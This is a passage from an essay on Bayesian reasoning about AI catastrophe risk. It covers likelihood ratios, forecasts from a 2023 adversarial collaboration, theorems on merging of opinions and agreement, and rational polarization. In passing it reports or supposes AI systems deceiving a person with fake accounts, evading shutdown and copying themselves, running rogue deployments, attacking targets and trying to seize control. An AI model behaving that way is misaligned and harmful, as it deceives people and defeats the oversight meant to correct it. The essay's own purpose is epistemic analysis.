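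Sceptics should also expect reassuring news, since people who are right usually see the evidence go their way. Carlsmith suggests that a sceptic in 2023 might have been waiting for a slump in AI research, slow and well-coordinated progress, or an absence of any sign of deception. By late 2026, METR had found that progress was speeding up, and Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to deceive a stranger. Suppose a sceptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% had given a slump a 50% chance and expected it to lower that estimate to 0.2%. If no slump came, the estimate had to rise to 1.8%, because the two possible results must average 1%. That is less than double the original estimate, so a sceptic can have been wrong about the slump and still be justified in giving a very low figure.

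Carlsmith's own estimate failed his test. He had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance that the relevant AI systems would arrive at 65%, which implied a chance of catastrophe of about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule he should have given such a rise less than a 50% chance, and he doubts that the news in between was strong enough to justify it. In such cases he advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number, even if the old one made the change look almost impossible. So when someone's estimate jumps after a new model appears, most of the jump may come from correcting an old mistake, and its size is a poor measure of the strength of the new evidence.

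## What likelihood ratio would close the gap?

The evidence from 2022 to 2026 seems to warrant likelihood ratios of 5 to 1 or less for most readers. The gap between the two sides is far larger. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%. Those are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 208, or 7.7 bits.

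Moving from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence favouring catastrophe by 208 to 1, and moving from 20% to 0.12% would take equally strong evidence against it. A six in the loaded-die example was worth 2 to 1. Eight independent observations of that strength would be enough for either move, because they multiply to 256 to 1.

Pieces of news about AI are seldom independent, though. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own forecasting questions. If the first alarming result is worth 2 to 1 and each later one only 1.3 to 1, because it partly repeats what people already know, reaching 208 to 1 takes 19 results instead of eight. A bigger problem is that the calculation updates only the skeptic's probability, even though the concerned person sees the same news.

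### When both sides read the evidence the same way

If both people instead see the evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, they multiply their odds by the same number, so the concerned person's odds remain 208 times the sceptic's. Evidence strong enough to raise the sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would also raise the concerned person from 20% to 98%.

| Shared likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
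|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 1 against catastrophe | 0.005% | 0.99% | 1.0 |
| 2 to 1 against | 0.06% | 11.1% | 11.1 |
| No evidence | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 2 to 1 for catastrophe | 0.24% | 33.3% | 33.1 |
| 10 to 1 for | 1.2% | 71.4% | 70.2 |
| 58 to 1 for | 6.5% | 93.5% | 87.0 |
| 1,000 to 1 for | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45.0 |
| 7,500 to 1 for | 90.0% | 99.9% | 9.9 |

The gap is 7.7 bits in every row. The two percentages are close only near 0% or 100%, where a large change in the odds barely changes the probability. They are furthest apart at a likelihood ratio of 58 to 1, which puts the two people equally far from 50%, on opposite sides.

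Shared evidence for catastrophe widens the gap in percentage points before narrowing it, whereas shared evidence against catastrophe narrows it from the start. A 2 to 1 observation in favour of catastrophe widens the gap from 20 points to 33. The gap doesn't return to 20 until the shared evidence reaches about 3,300 to 1, which puts the sceptic at 80%. A pollster comparing percentages before and after an alarming incident could therefore conclude that opinion had polarised, even if everyone had given the incident the same likelihood ratio.

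Bringing both people below 1% takes 4.6 bits of shared evidence, and bringing both above 90% takes 12.9. Agreeing that catastrophe is unlikely takes less evidence because both start below 50%.

People who have to act on these numbers may care more about whether a probability crosses a threshold than about either kind of gap. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic, Gus, who wrote "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In another comment, a sceptic argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die call for the same policy response. For someone with that view, shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 could settle much of the practical argument, because it would raise the sceptic's probability above 1%, even though it would also widen the gap to 70 percentage points.

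### The ratios behind people's forecasts

Participants in the collaboration didn't state likelihood ratios, but we can calculate them from their forecasts. The study's public data set, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, lists each participant's probability of catastrophe, their probability of some event, and their probability of catastrophe if the event happens. Then

likelihood ratio of the event = odds of catastrophe if it happens ÷ odds of catastrophe now

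In one entry, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the probability of catastrophe at 3%. The event required both that at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 would rely on AI and that a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this event a 15% chance and would still put catastrophe at 3% if it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Most participants would learn more than that from at least one question. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of each person's best question as a percentage of the maximum value of information. The median was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The researchers illustrate these figures with two invented forecasters, each with a 20% chance of seeing the event they ask about.

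| | Estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical forecaster | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The event in the concerned forecaster's best question is evidence of about 5 to 1 against catastrophe, and the event in the sceptic's is evidence of about 3.5 to 1 for it. Suppose the two events are independent and each forecaster updates only on their own. If both events happen, which has a 4% chance, the gap shrinks from 5.0 bits to 0.9. The most likely outcome, at 64%, is that neither happens. Both forecasters then become more confident in their original views, and the gap widens to 6.7 bits.

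The expert panel's forecasts for 2026 imply ratios of a similar size. In the panel's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute obtained a median 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The odds differ by a factor of 5.4, which is roughly the likelihood ratio for learning that progress is rapid rather than slow. For a catastrophe by 2050, the medians of 1% and 5% give a ratio of 5.2. For 2030, the medians of 0.08% and 1% give nearly 13, as we would expect if speed matters most when the date is close.

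Someone who doesn't yet know which scenario they are in would learn less from finding out that progress is rapid. If their overall estimate is between 4% and 8%, the rough range calculated earlier for the panel, that news has a likelihood ratio of between 1.3 and 2.7 to 1 in favor of catastrophe. News of slow progress would have a ratio of between 2 and 4.3 to 1 against it.

All of these panel ratios are illustrative, because the expert with the median answer for slow progress may not be the one with the median answer for rapid progress. The institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It calculated each respondent's share and then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The same method would show how much the likelihood ratio for rapid progress varies among experts.

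If the sceptic and the concerned person both accepted a likelihood ratio of 5.4 to 1, their probabilities would move to 0.65% and 58%. They would still be 7.7 bits apart.

### Different ratios for the same event

The gap in bits shrinks only when two people give the same event different likelihood ratios. A gap of 208 to 1 closes only if the sceptic's ratio is 208 times the concerned person's.

This can happen without either of them misreading anything. Ann and Ben, the invented pair who put catastrophe at 1% and 40%, would both move to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion. The explosion would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 891 to 1 for Ann and 13.5 to 1 for Ben. Ann's ratio is 66 times Ben's because his starting odds were 66 times hers. Their ratios differ because Ann gives the explosion only a 0.1% chance in a world without catastrophe, while Ben gives it 7%.

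The real participants' answers imply the same likelihood ratio for both groups for some events, and a larger ratio for one group than the other for others. The next table compares the groups' medians at the start of the study, 0.1% and 25%, with their medians if each event happens by 2030. The starting gap is 8.4 bits.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2 to 1 for | 2 to 1 for | 8.4 bits |
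| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 2 to 1 against | 3 to 1 against | 7.8 bits |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 10 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 for | 5.3 bits |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 10 to 1 for | 1 to 1 | 5.0 bits |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 against | 4.3 bits |

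These ratios are rough because the medians can come from different people and participants sometimes gave different starting estimates for different questions. Even so, the war question is a good example of evidence that both sides interpret similarly. Their medians would rise to 0.2% and 40%, which widens the gap from 25 to 40 percentage points but leaves it unchanged when measured in bits.

Concerned participants disagreed about whether the evaluators' finding should make them more or less worried. Xander would go from 35% to 45%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because the finding would mean that people were testing AI well enough to catch such abilities by 2030. Riley saw both effects and didn't know which was larger.

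METR has not reported anything quite so alarming, even in its early-2026 study of rogue deployments.

Suppose that evaluators did report the full set of abilities and that experts also agreed on a solution to alignment. If each finding carried the same weight as it would alone, the sceptics' median would be 1% and the concerned group's 2%, only one bit apart. If the two findings are independent, the median sceptic's forecasts imply a 0.05% chance of both by 2030, and the median concerned participant's imply 1.25%. For both to happen, AI would have to turn out more dangerous than the sceptics expected and easier to make safe than the concerned participants expected.

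### Could anything be worth hundreds to one?

An event with a likelihood ratio of 208 to 1 in favour of catastrophe can have at most a 1 in 208 chance of happening if no catastrophe is coming. A sceptic who starts with a 0.12% probability of catastrophe must therefore give the event no more than a 0.6% chance overall. The collaboration collected forecasts on 37 questions, and the sceptics' median was that low for only three of them. Two were versions of the same question, about AI causing two disasters with a rising number of deaths. The third was whether AI would be found to have deliberately swung a democratic election, acting on its own.

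Sceptics' forecasts implied likelihood ratios far below 208 for both events. The disasters would raise their median probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, a ratio of 13. For the election, Rosenberg and colleagues give the updated median as 1% in one place and 1.5% in another, a ratio of 10 or 15. Working backwards from the medians, sceptics gave the disasters about a 3% chance of happening by 2030 if a catastrophe was coming by 2100, and a 0.25% chance if it wasn't. The 3% figure is low, presumably because they expected any catastrophe to come late in the century and its warning signs to appear after 2030. An event that is very unlikely without a coming catastrophe is still only modest evidence for one if it is also unlikely when a catastrophe is coming.

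Warnings also count for less as evidence of catastrophe when people expect others to act on them. One sceptic, James, thought that if the evaluators found the abilities, people would probably strengthen safeguards. He also pointed out that an AI might barely have the abilities, and that showing them in a test doesn't mean it would use them to hurt anyone.

The same objections could apply to an AI that tried to seize control of a country and failed. A concerned person might see the attempt as proof that the theory was right, while a sceptic might take its failure as proof that people can win. Both would assign the attempt a likelihood ratio of hundreds to one only if they thought it very unlikely in any world where people keep control, and the sceptic doesn't have to accept that.

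The same calculation applies to good news. On the concerned group's median figures, an agreed solution to alignment has a 6.5% chance of appearing by 2030 if no catastrophe is coming and a 0.4% chance if one is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1. For the ratio to reach 208 to 1, the 0.4% would have to fall to 0.03%. A chance that low is hard to justify, because companies could still fail to use a theoretical solution or could apply it badly.

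Sceptics and the concerned group both gave the solution a 5% chance of appearing, but its appearance would not change the sceptics' median estimate. Experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted, so part of its value as evidence depends on trusting those experts. If 2030 arrives without a solution, a concerned person who starts at 25% and accepts these figures has to move up to 26.2%.

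Weaker pieces of evidence could still add up to hundreds to one over several decades, but the two sides should differ greatly in how likely they think that is. Under the limit on large rises in probability in Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), a sceptic at 0.12% can consistently assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20%, which is 167 times higher. A concerned person at 20% already thinks there will probably be no catastrophe, so they can consistently assign a chance of up to 80% to one day coming down to 0.12%.

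## Does shared evidence have to bring rational people together?

Weak pieces of evidence could in principle add up over decades until a sceptic and a concerned person gave the same estimate. Several theorems give conditions under which people who follow Bayes' rule and see the same evidence will almost inevitably come to agree. Defenders of Bayesian methods have often cited these theorems to argue that personal priors do little lasting harm. Later results show that the same evidence can also move rational people further apart.

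### How priors wash out

Two people are about to watch a long series of tosses of a bent coin. One expects it to land heads 10% of the time and the other expects 90%. Each is about as confident as if they had already watched ten tosses, with one head in the first case and nine in the second. Statisticians write these priors as Beta(1, 9) and Beta(9, 1), and updating them only requires counting:

expected share of heads = (imagined heads + observed heads) ÷ (10 + observed tosses)

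If 50 of the next 100 tosses land heads, the first person now puts the probability of heads on the following toss at 51/110, or 46%, and the second puts it at 59/110, or 54%. The gap has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 7. After n tosses the gap is 8/(10 + n), however the coin lands, so it falls to one point after 790 tosses.

In log-odds, the gap falls from 6.3 bits to 0.4. As shown earlier, two people who agree on a likelihood ratio stay the same number of bits apart, but these two disagree about the ratio. The 100 tosses are almost 8 to 1 evidence that the next toss will be heads for the first person, and almost 8 to 1 evidence against it for the second, who expected 90 heads and saw 50.

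Shared evidence can bring people together on a yes-or-no question by making them all nearly certain of the same answer. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes a world that is in either state A or state B and a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true state with a known probability. If that probability is 60%, each signal multiplies the odds of the state it points to by 1.5. Two people who start at 10% and 90% for A will always stay 6.3 bits apart in log-odds. But if A is true, the signals for A will outnumber those for B by 17 after about 85 signals on average, and the two people will then be at 99.1% and 99.99%. This requires many independent signals, and both people have to know how reliable the signals are.

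### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result, which covers evidence of any kind. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, set out what it assumes. Call the two people's probabilities P and Q. P must treat as impossible everything that Q treats as impossible, so that if Q(A) = 0, then P(A) = 0. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. Both people must also see the same evidence, which has to keep accumulating without any time limit until it settles every question they are considering. Then, with probability 1 according to P,

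largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|, over all events A, → 0 as n → ∞

If, in addition, every event with zero probability under P has zero probability under Q, both people expect their opinions to merge. The theorem allows them to start as far apart as 99% and 1% on the same event, but not with one at one in a million and the other at exactly zero.

The theorem is mainly about predictions. Two people who have watched the same coin long enough will give nearly the same probability to anything it might do later, such as landing heads in more than half of the remaining tosses. The theorem doesn't specify how quickly their predictions converge, so "long enough" could mean a hundred tosses or a trillion.

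"With probability 1" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the probability is calculated using P itself. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint that a related theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they actually will.

Nielsen and Stewart mainly object to absolute continuity. They think it assumes a great deal of initial agreement and that rationality doesn't require it. They worked out what happens when P meets the condition only partly, splitting P into a part that meets it, with weight δ, and a part that contradicts Q completely, with weight 1 − δ. P must then give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to the opposite extreme, in which there is always some event that one person considers almost certain and the other almost impossible, which leaves no probability that the two settle at a moderate distance.

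This result is less alarming than it looks, because people can disagree permanently about a hypothesis and still make similar predictions. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that a coin is exactly fair and spreads the other 90% evenly over all possible biases. A second person spreads the whole 100% evenly, which gives exact fairness a probability of zero. If the coin is exactly fair, the first person will become nearly certain of that after enough tosses, while the second will never believe it. Yet both will then expect about half of the next hundred tosses to land heads. They disagree only about whether the coin is exactly fair or very nearly fair, which no finite number of tosses could settle.

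Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, found another exception. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice allow probabilities that break a standard rule about adding up infinitely many separate possibilities. People with such probabilities can start with compatible opinions and still disagree for ever. This exception is also remote from arguments about AI, where nobody has infinitely many observations.

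### Can rational people agree to disagree?

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns two people who start with the same prior and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even without a long stream of evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

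Liang gives an example of how two people might come to agree. Someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and it is 1. Bob is told only whether the number is in the group 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. Carly is told only whether it is in the group 1 to 4, 5 to 8 or 9 alone. Bob therefore learns that the number is between 1 and 3, and Carly learns that it is between 1 and 4. Each also knows the other's groups. Asked for the probability that the number is 3 or 4, Bob says one third and Carly says one half.

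Neither learns anything from the other's answer, so both repeat their own. But Carly can learn something from Bob's repetition. If his group had been 4 to 6, he could have worked out from her "one half" that the number was 4, and would have changed his answer to 100%. Since he didn't, the number must be between 1 and 3, and Carly changes her answer to one third.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges like this always end in agreement when the number of possibilities is finite. But the two people may agree on a worse answer than they would reach by pooling what they know. In another of Liang's examples, two people both say 50% and the exchange ends, although their combined information would prove the claim true.

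In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether such conversations might take absurdly long. He had expected that they would, and that this would explain why honest people disagree. Instead he proved that two people with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²) messages

Two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior would need at most 1,000 messages to have a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points, however much each of them knows. Roughly, as long as they disagree by more than the chosen margin, each message moves someone's estimate by about that much. The estimate moves at random between 0 and 1, and it can't take many steps of that size before it reaches one end. Aaronson also found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate ideal reasoners, but the computation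 required grows so fast as the margin shrinks that he called it impractical.

If Alice puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%, and they share a common prior, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90%, on average, once he hears her estimate. Few people who state a P(doom) expect that of others. Aaronson concluded that the common prior is the assumption that fails in real conversations. Robin Hanson had argued that people need a reason to favour the prior they happen to have. Aaronson replied that calculating what you would think with someone else's prior is very different from adopting it.

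The 2023 adversarial collaboration fits his conclusion. Its participants argued for eight weeks, so lack of time poorly explains the 7.7-bit gap that remained between the two groups. They could still have shared a prior and disagreed if they doubted each other's reasoning, because Aumann's theorem applies only if each person takes the other's figure as the honest result of applying Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks a superforecaster has misunderstood the argument won't treat their persistence the way Carly treats Bob's.

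### When nobody is sure what the signals mean

If people with different priors agree on what future evidence would mean, each side expects good evidence to bring the other closer to its own view, although at most one side can be right. Suppose a test for danger gives the right answer 80% of the time, and two people put the probability of danger at 10% and 50%. The first thinks the test will probably find no danger, and so expects the second's estimate to fall to 36% on average. The second expects the first's estimate to rise to 17% on average. Liang presents a general version of this result, by Kartik, Lee and Suen.

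Shared evidence need not bring rational people together if they are unsure how it relates to the question. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) modelled people who see an endless series of public signals but don't know exactly how often each signal should appear in each state of the world. These people learn how often each signal does appear, but if the same frequency could occur in either state, they may never learn which state they are in.

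Liang's simplified version of their model is easy to illustrate with numbers. Ines and Karl both put the chance that AI is dangerous at 10% and read the same reports about AI systems. Ines is 99% sure that between 75% and 85% of reports will be alarming if AI is dangerous, and that the same share will be reassuring if it is safe. Karl is equally sure that the range is 60% to 70%. Each spreads the remaining 1% over all other possible shares.

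| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reports | 10% | 10% |
| After 10 reports, 8 of them alarming | 97% | 77% |
| After 1,000 reports, 800 of them alarming | 99.1% | 10% |

Karl is more worried after ten reports, but after a thousand he returns to his original estimate of the danger. Ten reports are too few to distinguish a true rate of 80% from 65%, so he takes the eight alarming ones as a sign of danger. After a thousand, he knows that the rate is 80%. He had thought that rate very unlikely, and equally so whether AI was dangerous or safe, so it is not evidence for either. Ines and Karl now agree that about 80% of future reports will be alarming, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they disagree about what those reports are evidence of.

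A reversal like Karl's can be reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues compare such cases to a search by inspectors for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Traces of radioactive material at one site are strong evidence, and traces at three sites look conclusive. If the inspectors found traces in every building in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a tiny amount of this uncertainty can produce large, permanent disagreement. This can happen if people's probabilities fall slowly as they consider frequencies further from the one they expect, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if they fall as fast as in a normal distribution. They also proved that if the uncertainty is small enough, two people's opinions will be very close for a long period in the middle, before they have enough data for the differences to matter.

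*Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that people who disagree about how biased a public source is can go on disagreeing however much it publishes. Much of the public evidence about the most advanced AI models comes from the companies that sell them, so readers who disagree about those companies' honesty are in a similar position.

### How one incident can move people in opposite directions

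Opinions can also diverge after a single observation. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when one person's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1, provided that the person who moves up wasn't already the lower of the two. In their most striking example, one person gives some claim G a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. Both people give a 50% chance that the coin and the claim will "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for a match become 10% and 90%. If it lands tails, they become 90% and 10%. Either result makes them disagree about the match because they already disagreed about G.

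Jern and colleagues, whose chess example appeared earlier, worked out when the same evidence can move people in opposite directions if they agree about how the world works and differ only in their priors. If the data depend only on whether the hypothesis is true, everyone must move in the same direction. Opposite movement requires a third factor that affects the data by some other route, such as which player has the white pieces. The same situations allow people to move apart or to move towards each other from opposite sides, so it is inconsistent to call moving together reasonable and moving apart always irrational.

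Warnings about AI have this structure. Dana and Omar both give catastrophe a 10% chance, and both are waiting to see whether a serious AI incident happens in the next few years. The third factor is whether warnings lead to effective responses. If they do, safe worlds tend to be those where an incident frightened people into acting in time, while the worlds headed for catastrophe are those where the danger stayed hidden. An incident then has a 60% chance of happening in a safe world and a 20% chance in a doomed one. If warnings don't lead to effective responses, an incident only shows that AI systems are dangerous, and its chance is 20% in a safe world and 60% in a doomed one.

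Dana and Omar agree on all four figures. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes they also both think catastrophe is equally likely whether or not warnings work. But Dana puts the chance that warnings work at 10%, while Omar puts it at 90%. Averaged over the two cases, Dana's probability of an incident is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 56%, in a doomed world and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%, in a safe one. Omar's probabilities are 24% in a doomed world and 56% in a safe one.

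| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that warnings work | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of an incident if catastrophe is coming | 56% | 24% |
| Chance of an incident if it isn't | 24% | 56% |
| Likelihood ratio of an incident | 2.3 to 1 for catastrophe | 2.3 to 1 against |
| Probability of catastrophe before | 10% | 10% |
| After an incident | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| After no incident | 6.0% | 16.1% |

One incident has put them 2.4 bits apart, though neither has made a mistake. Without an incident, they would also have disagreed, and Omar would have been more worried because he would have thought people were missing the warning they needed. News readers in 2026 had a similar choice of interpretation when AI agents attacked real targets and people noticed in time.

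More incidents would not bring Dana's and Omar's estimates back together. Suppose there is one opportunity for an incident every year, with the same probabilities, and incidents happen in 60% of years. Both will eventually be sure of that rate, but the rate fits two kinds of world equally well: a doomed one where warnings don't work and a safe one where they do. Dana thinks the two are equally likely, so her estimate approaches 50%. Omar thinks the safe one is 81 times as likely, so his approaches 1.2%. They end up 6.3 bits apart, even though they share endless evidence and agree completely on how to read it in each kind of world.

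*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which evidence brings people's beliefs closer together overall but drives them apart on the question they care about. The first incident has this effect on Dana and Omar. Their largest disagreement, about whether warnings work, shrinks from 80 percentage points to 75 because both now think warnings are more likely to work, while their disagreement about catastrophe grows from nothing to 16 points.

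More incidents would therefore be much less useful to them than direct evidence about the third factor. If Dana and Omar learned after the first incident that warnings lead to effective responses, both would put the probability of catastrophe at 3.6%, and if they learned that warnings don't, both would put it at 25%.

Whether people actually reason like this is harder to establish. In a well-known 1979 study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their original view. Two psychologists later wrote that no rational strategy could explain this behaviour, but Jern and colleagues found one. Readers who think that most researchers are biased against their view can reasonably blame that bias for the study they disagree with. As with the nuclear power experiment, Jern and colleagues don't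 claim that the participants reasoned this way.

They also ran their own experiment, in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient, then saw two contradictory test results. For some participants, background information about how common each disease was made it reasonable to dismiss one result and become more confident in the original diagnosis. In one version of the task, 43% of this group did become more confident, compared with 22% of a control group. In another version, this group most often became less confident. People's reactions partly matched what the background information justified, but many participants departed from it.

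### One event and a deadline

AI will either cause a catastrophe by 2100 or it won't, so people can't estimate the probability by counting outcomes over many cases, as they could with coin flips. They can count smaller events, such as tests in which models deceive their evaluators, and their predictions about those events should converge. But their estimates of catastrophe will converge only if they also agree on how the smaller events are connected to it.

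Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't need repetitions, but it does require two people to agree about which events are impossible. For the catastrophe itself, they easily meet this condition if both their estimates lie strictly between 0% and 100%, though the seven tournament participants who gave extinction a probability of zero did not. The two people must also agree about what is impossible in the rest of the evidence they might see, which is hard to check. The theorem also needs unlimited time, so it doesn't limit how far apart their estimates can be in 2030 or 2090, before the 2100 deadline.

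Aumann's theorem suits the question better, because it applies to a single event and doesn't require anyone to wait. Aaronson's thousand messages would fit easily into an eight-week collaboration. But people arguing about AI lack the common prior the theorem requires, and they lack confidence that the other side is reasoning correctly.

The permanent disagreement that Acemoglu and colleagues describe also requires unlimited data, so it can't strictly explain a dispute in 2026. Their finding about the middle period, which might suggest that opinions should be converging now, applies only to people who are almost sure what the signals mean. The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed even about whether explosive economic growth would be a good or a bad sign, which suggests that the meaning of the signals is far from settled.

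A single observation can lead rational people to update in opposite directions if they have different background beliefs, and this can happen on several subjects at once. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can push Bayesians towards opposite extremes on every issue they are considering while making each person's own views more consistent.

These results do not show that people are always rational when they become more extreme. *Rational Polarization* points out that, whatever your background beliefs, Bayesian updating does not allow you to expect your estimate to rise or fall on average. Dana's estimate rises to 20.6% if there is an incident, so it has to fall if there isn't one, in her case to 6.0%. Someone who becomes more worried after an incident, and also after a quiet year because the danger must be hidden, is not updating as Dana does, and neither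 is a sceptic who is reassured by both.

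## Is AI catastrophe a question that evidence cannot settle in time?

Dana and Omar could disagree forever because they never learned what AI incidents were evidence of. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, argues more broadly that the evidence available before an AI catastrophe cannot determine its probability, even for a perfect Bayesian with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give nearly the same figure from the available evidence. By this definition, the chance that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical and P(doom) is not.

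### Asteroids and AI

Nobody has ever seen an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but astronomers can still estimate the chance of one from ordinary observations. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth will appear in different places from one that will miss, so each new sighting rules out some possible orbits, and two astronomers who start with different priors will soon agree.

The author thinks AI provides no observations like these. An account of AI that ends in disaster and one that ends in safety can both predict everything that has happened so far. If they predict it equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and studying the record doesn't change anyone's odds.

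The essay borrows a term for this from the economist Charles Manski: a quantity is "partially identified" if the data can narrow it to a range but no further. Suppose 60 out of 100 people tell a pollster that they support a law, 20 oppose it and 20 refuse to answer. The share who support it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Polling a million people would leave the range just as wide if a fifth of them still refused. The author thinks the history of AI also narrows P(doom) only to a range, and that people who give a single figure have picked a point in it for reasons other than that history.

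### Is the equal fit shown or assumed?

The main theorem in the essay's formal appendix describes what follows "if screening holds", where screening is the author's term for equal fit. The author never shows that screening holds for AI.

The example of two rival frameworks doesn't show this either, because it doesn't test how well each framework predicted the record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality". The author concedes in footnotes that the two men aren't running competing simulations and mainly disagree about how to reach a decision. Bostrom takes P(doom) as an input and works out the best policy for values from 1% to 99%.

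The tournament's experts and superforecasters wrote down their predictions, and one group gave clearly higher probabilities than the other to the AI results that followed. But those results were mostly evidence about the speed of progress.

The author also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave priors unchanged. Suppose one account puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The chance of a thousand safe years would be 0.004% on the first account and 90% on the second, so seeing them would favor the second by about 21,000 to 1. Safe years from 2027 to 2100 would favor it by only about 2 to 1. The author's claim is therefore wrong for accounts like these, though it is nearly right over the decades in which people have to make decisions.

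A commenter objected more generally that if a moon-sized meteor were approaching a planet that no meteor had ever hit, its inhabitants could still use physics to predict what would happen. The commenter argued that people likewise know an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that both sides constantly appeal to this knowledge. The commenter concluded that an ideal reasoner could settle the question with today's information, if necessary by simulating, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligence.

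The author accepted the meteor example, because everyone agrees on how meteors work, but replied that everyday facts help only if the rival accounts make different predictions about them. Unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing data, because the reasoner wouldn't know which causal laws to simulate. The author granted that existing frameworks differ in accuracy "on some dimensions", but pointed out that parts of a model can be replaced separately. A pessimist whose economic predictions failed could adopt the optimist's economics and keep the part of the model that predicts disaster. Once both sides had adopted the most accurate parts of each other's models, the models would fit the record equally well.

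This reply proves too much, because it would apply equally to asteroids. Someone could accept all of astronomy but add that gravity will change in 2030, and no past observation would count against that claim. Astronomers would reject it as an arbitrary exception, which is a judgement about priors. Estimates of asteroid risk are stable partly because people share that judgement.

People do not share such a judgement about AI, since sceptics and concerned people each think the other side is making the extraordinary claim. AI therefore does differ from asteroids, but by less than the author suggests.

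The commenter's ideal reasoner doesn't help real people much, because they have to act before they have worked out everything their knowledge implies. But the objection does show that the essay, by assuming an ideal reasoner, leaves out the part of the disagreement that comes from arguments people haven't thought through. They could reduce that part without new data.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint, but only about the pessimists. They write that they want to engage with their critics but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". One reader objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count. If the two accounts fit the record equally well, the complaint applies to both sides, because the record supports a sceptic's 0.12% no better than a concerned person's 20%.

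### Which future is simpler?

When evidence can't settle a question, the answer depends on the prior, and one popular way to choose a prior is to favour simple hypotheses. *Probabilities are not the right concept* illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which might be floating between Earth and Mars. We expect not to find it because we expect the laws of nature to be simple, without special exceptions for particular objects or dates, and we don't expect teapots to appear without a cause. But "simple" is hard to define exactly.

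Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise way to assign prior probabilities in 1964. His method represents each hypothesis as a computer program in zeros and ones, and halves its prior probability for every extra digit. The prior is then the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each digit. A hypothesis that takes 20 digits starts with 1,024 times the probability of one that takes 30, an advantage of ten bits.

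The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "an AI that deceives its makers", a story that ends in doom might be short, while one in which institutions adapt might take pages. In a language with a built-in command for adapting institutions, the story with the safe future could be shorter. The author calls this reversal a "complexity inversion".

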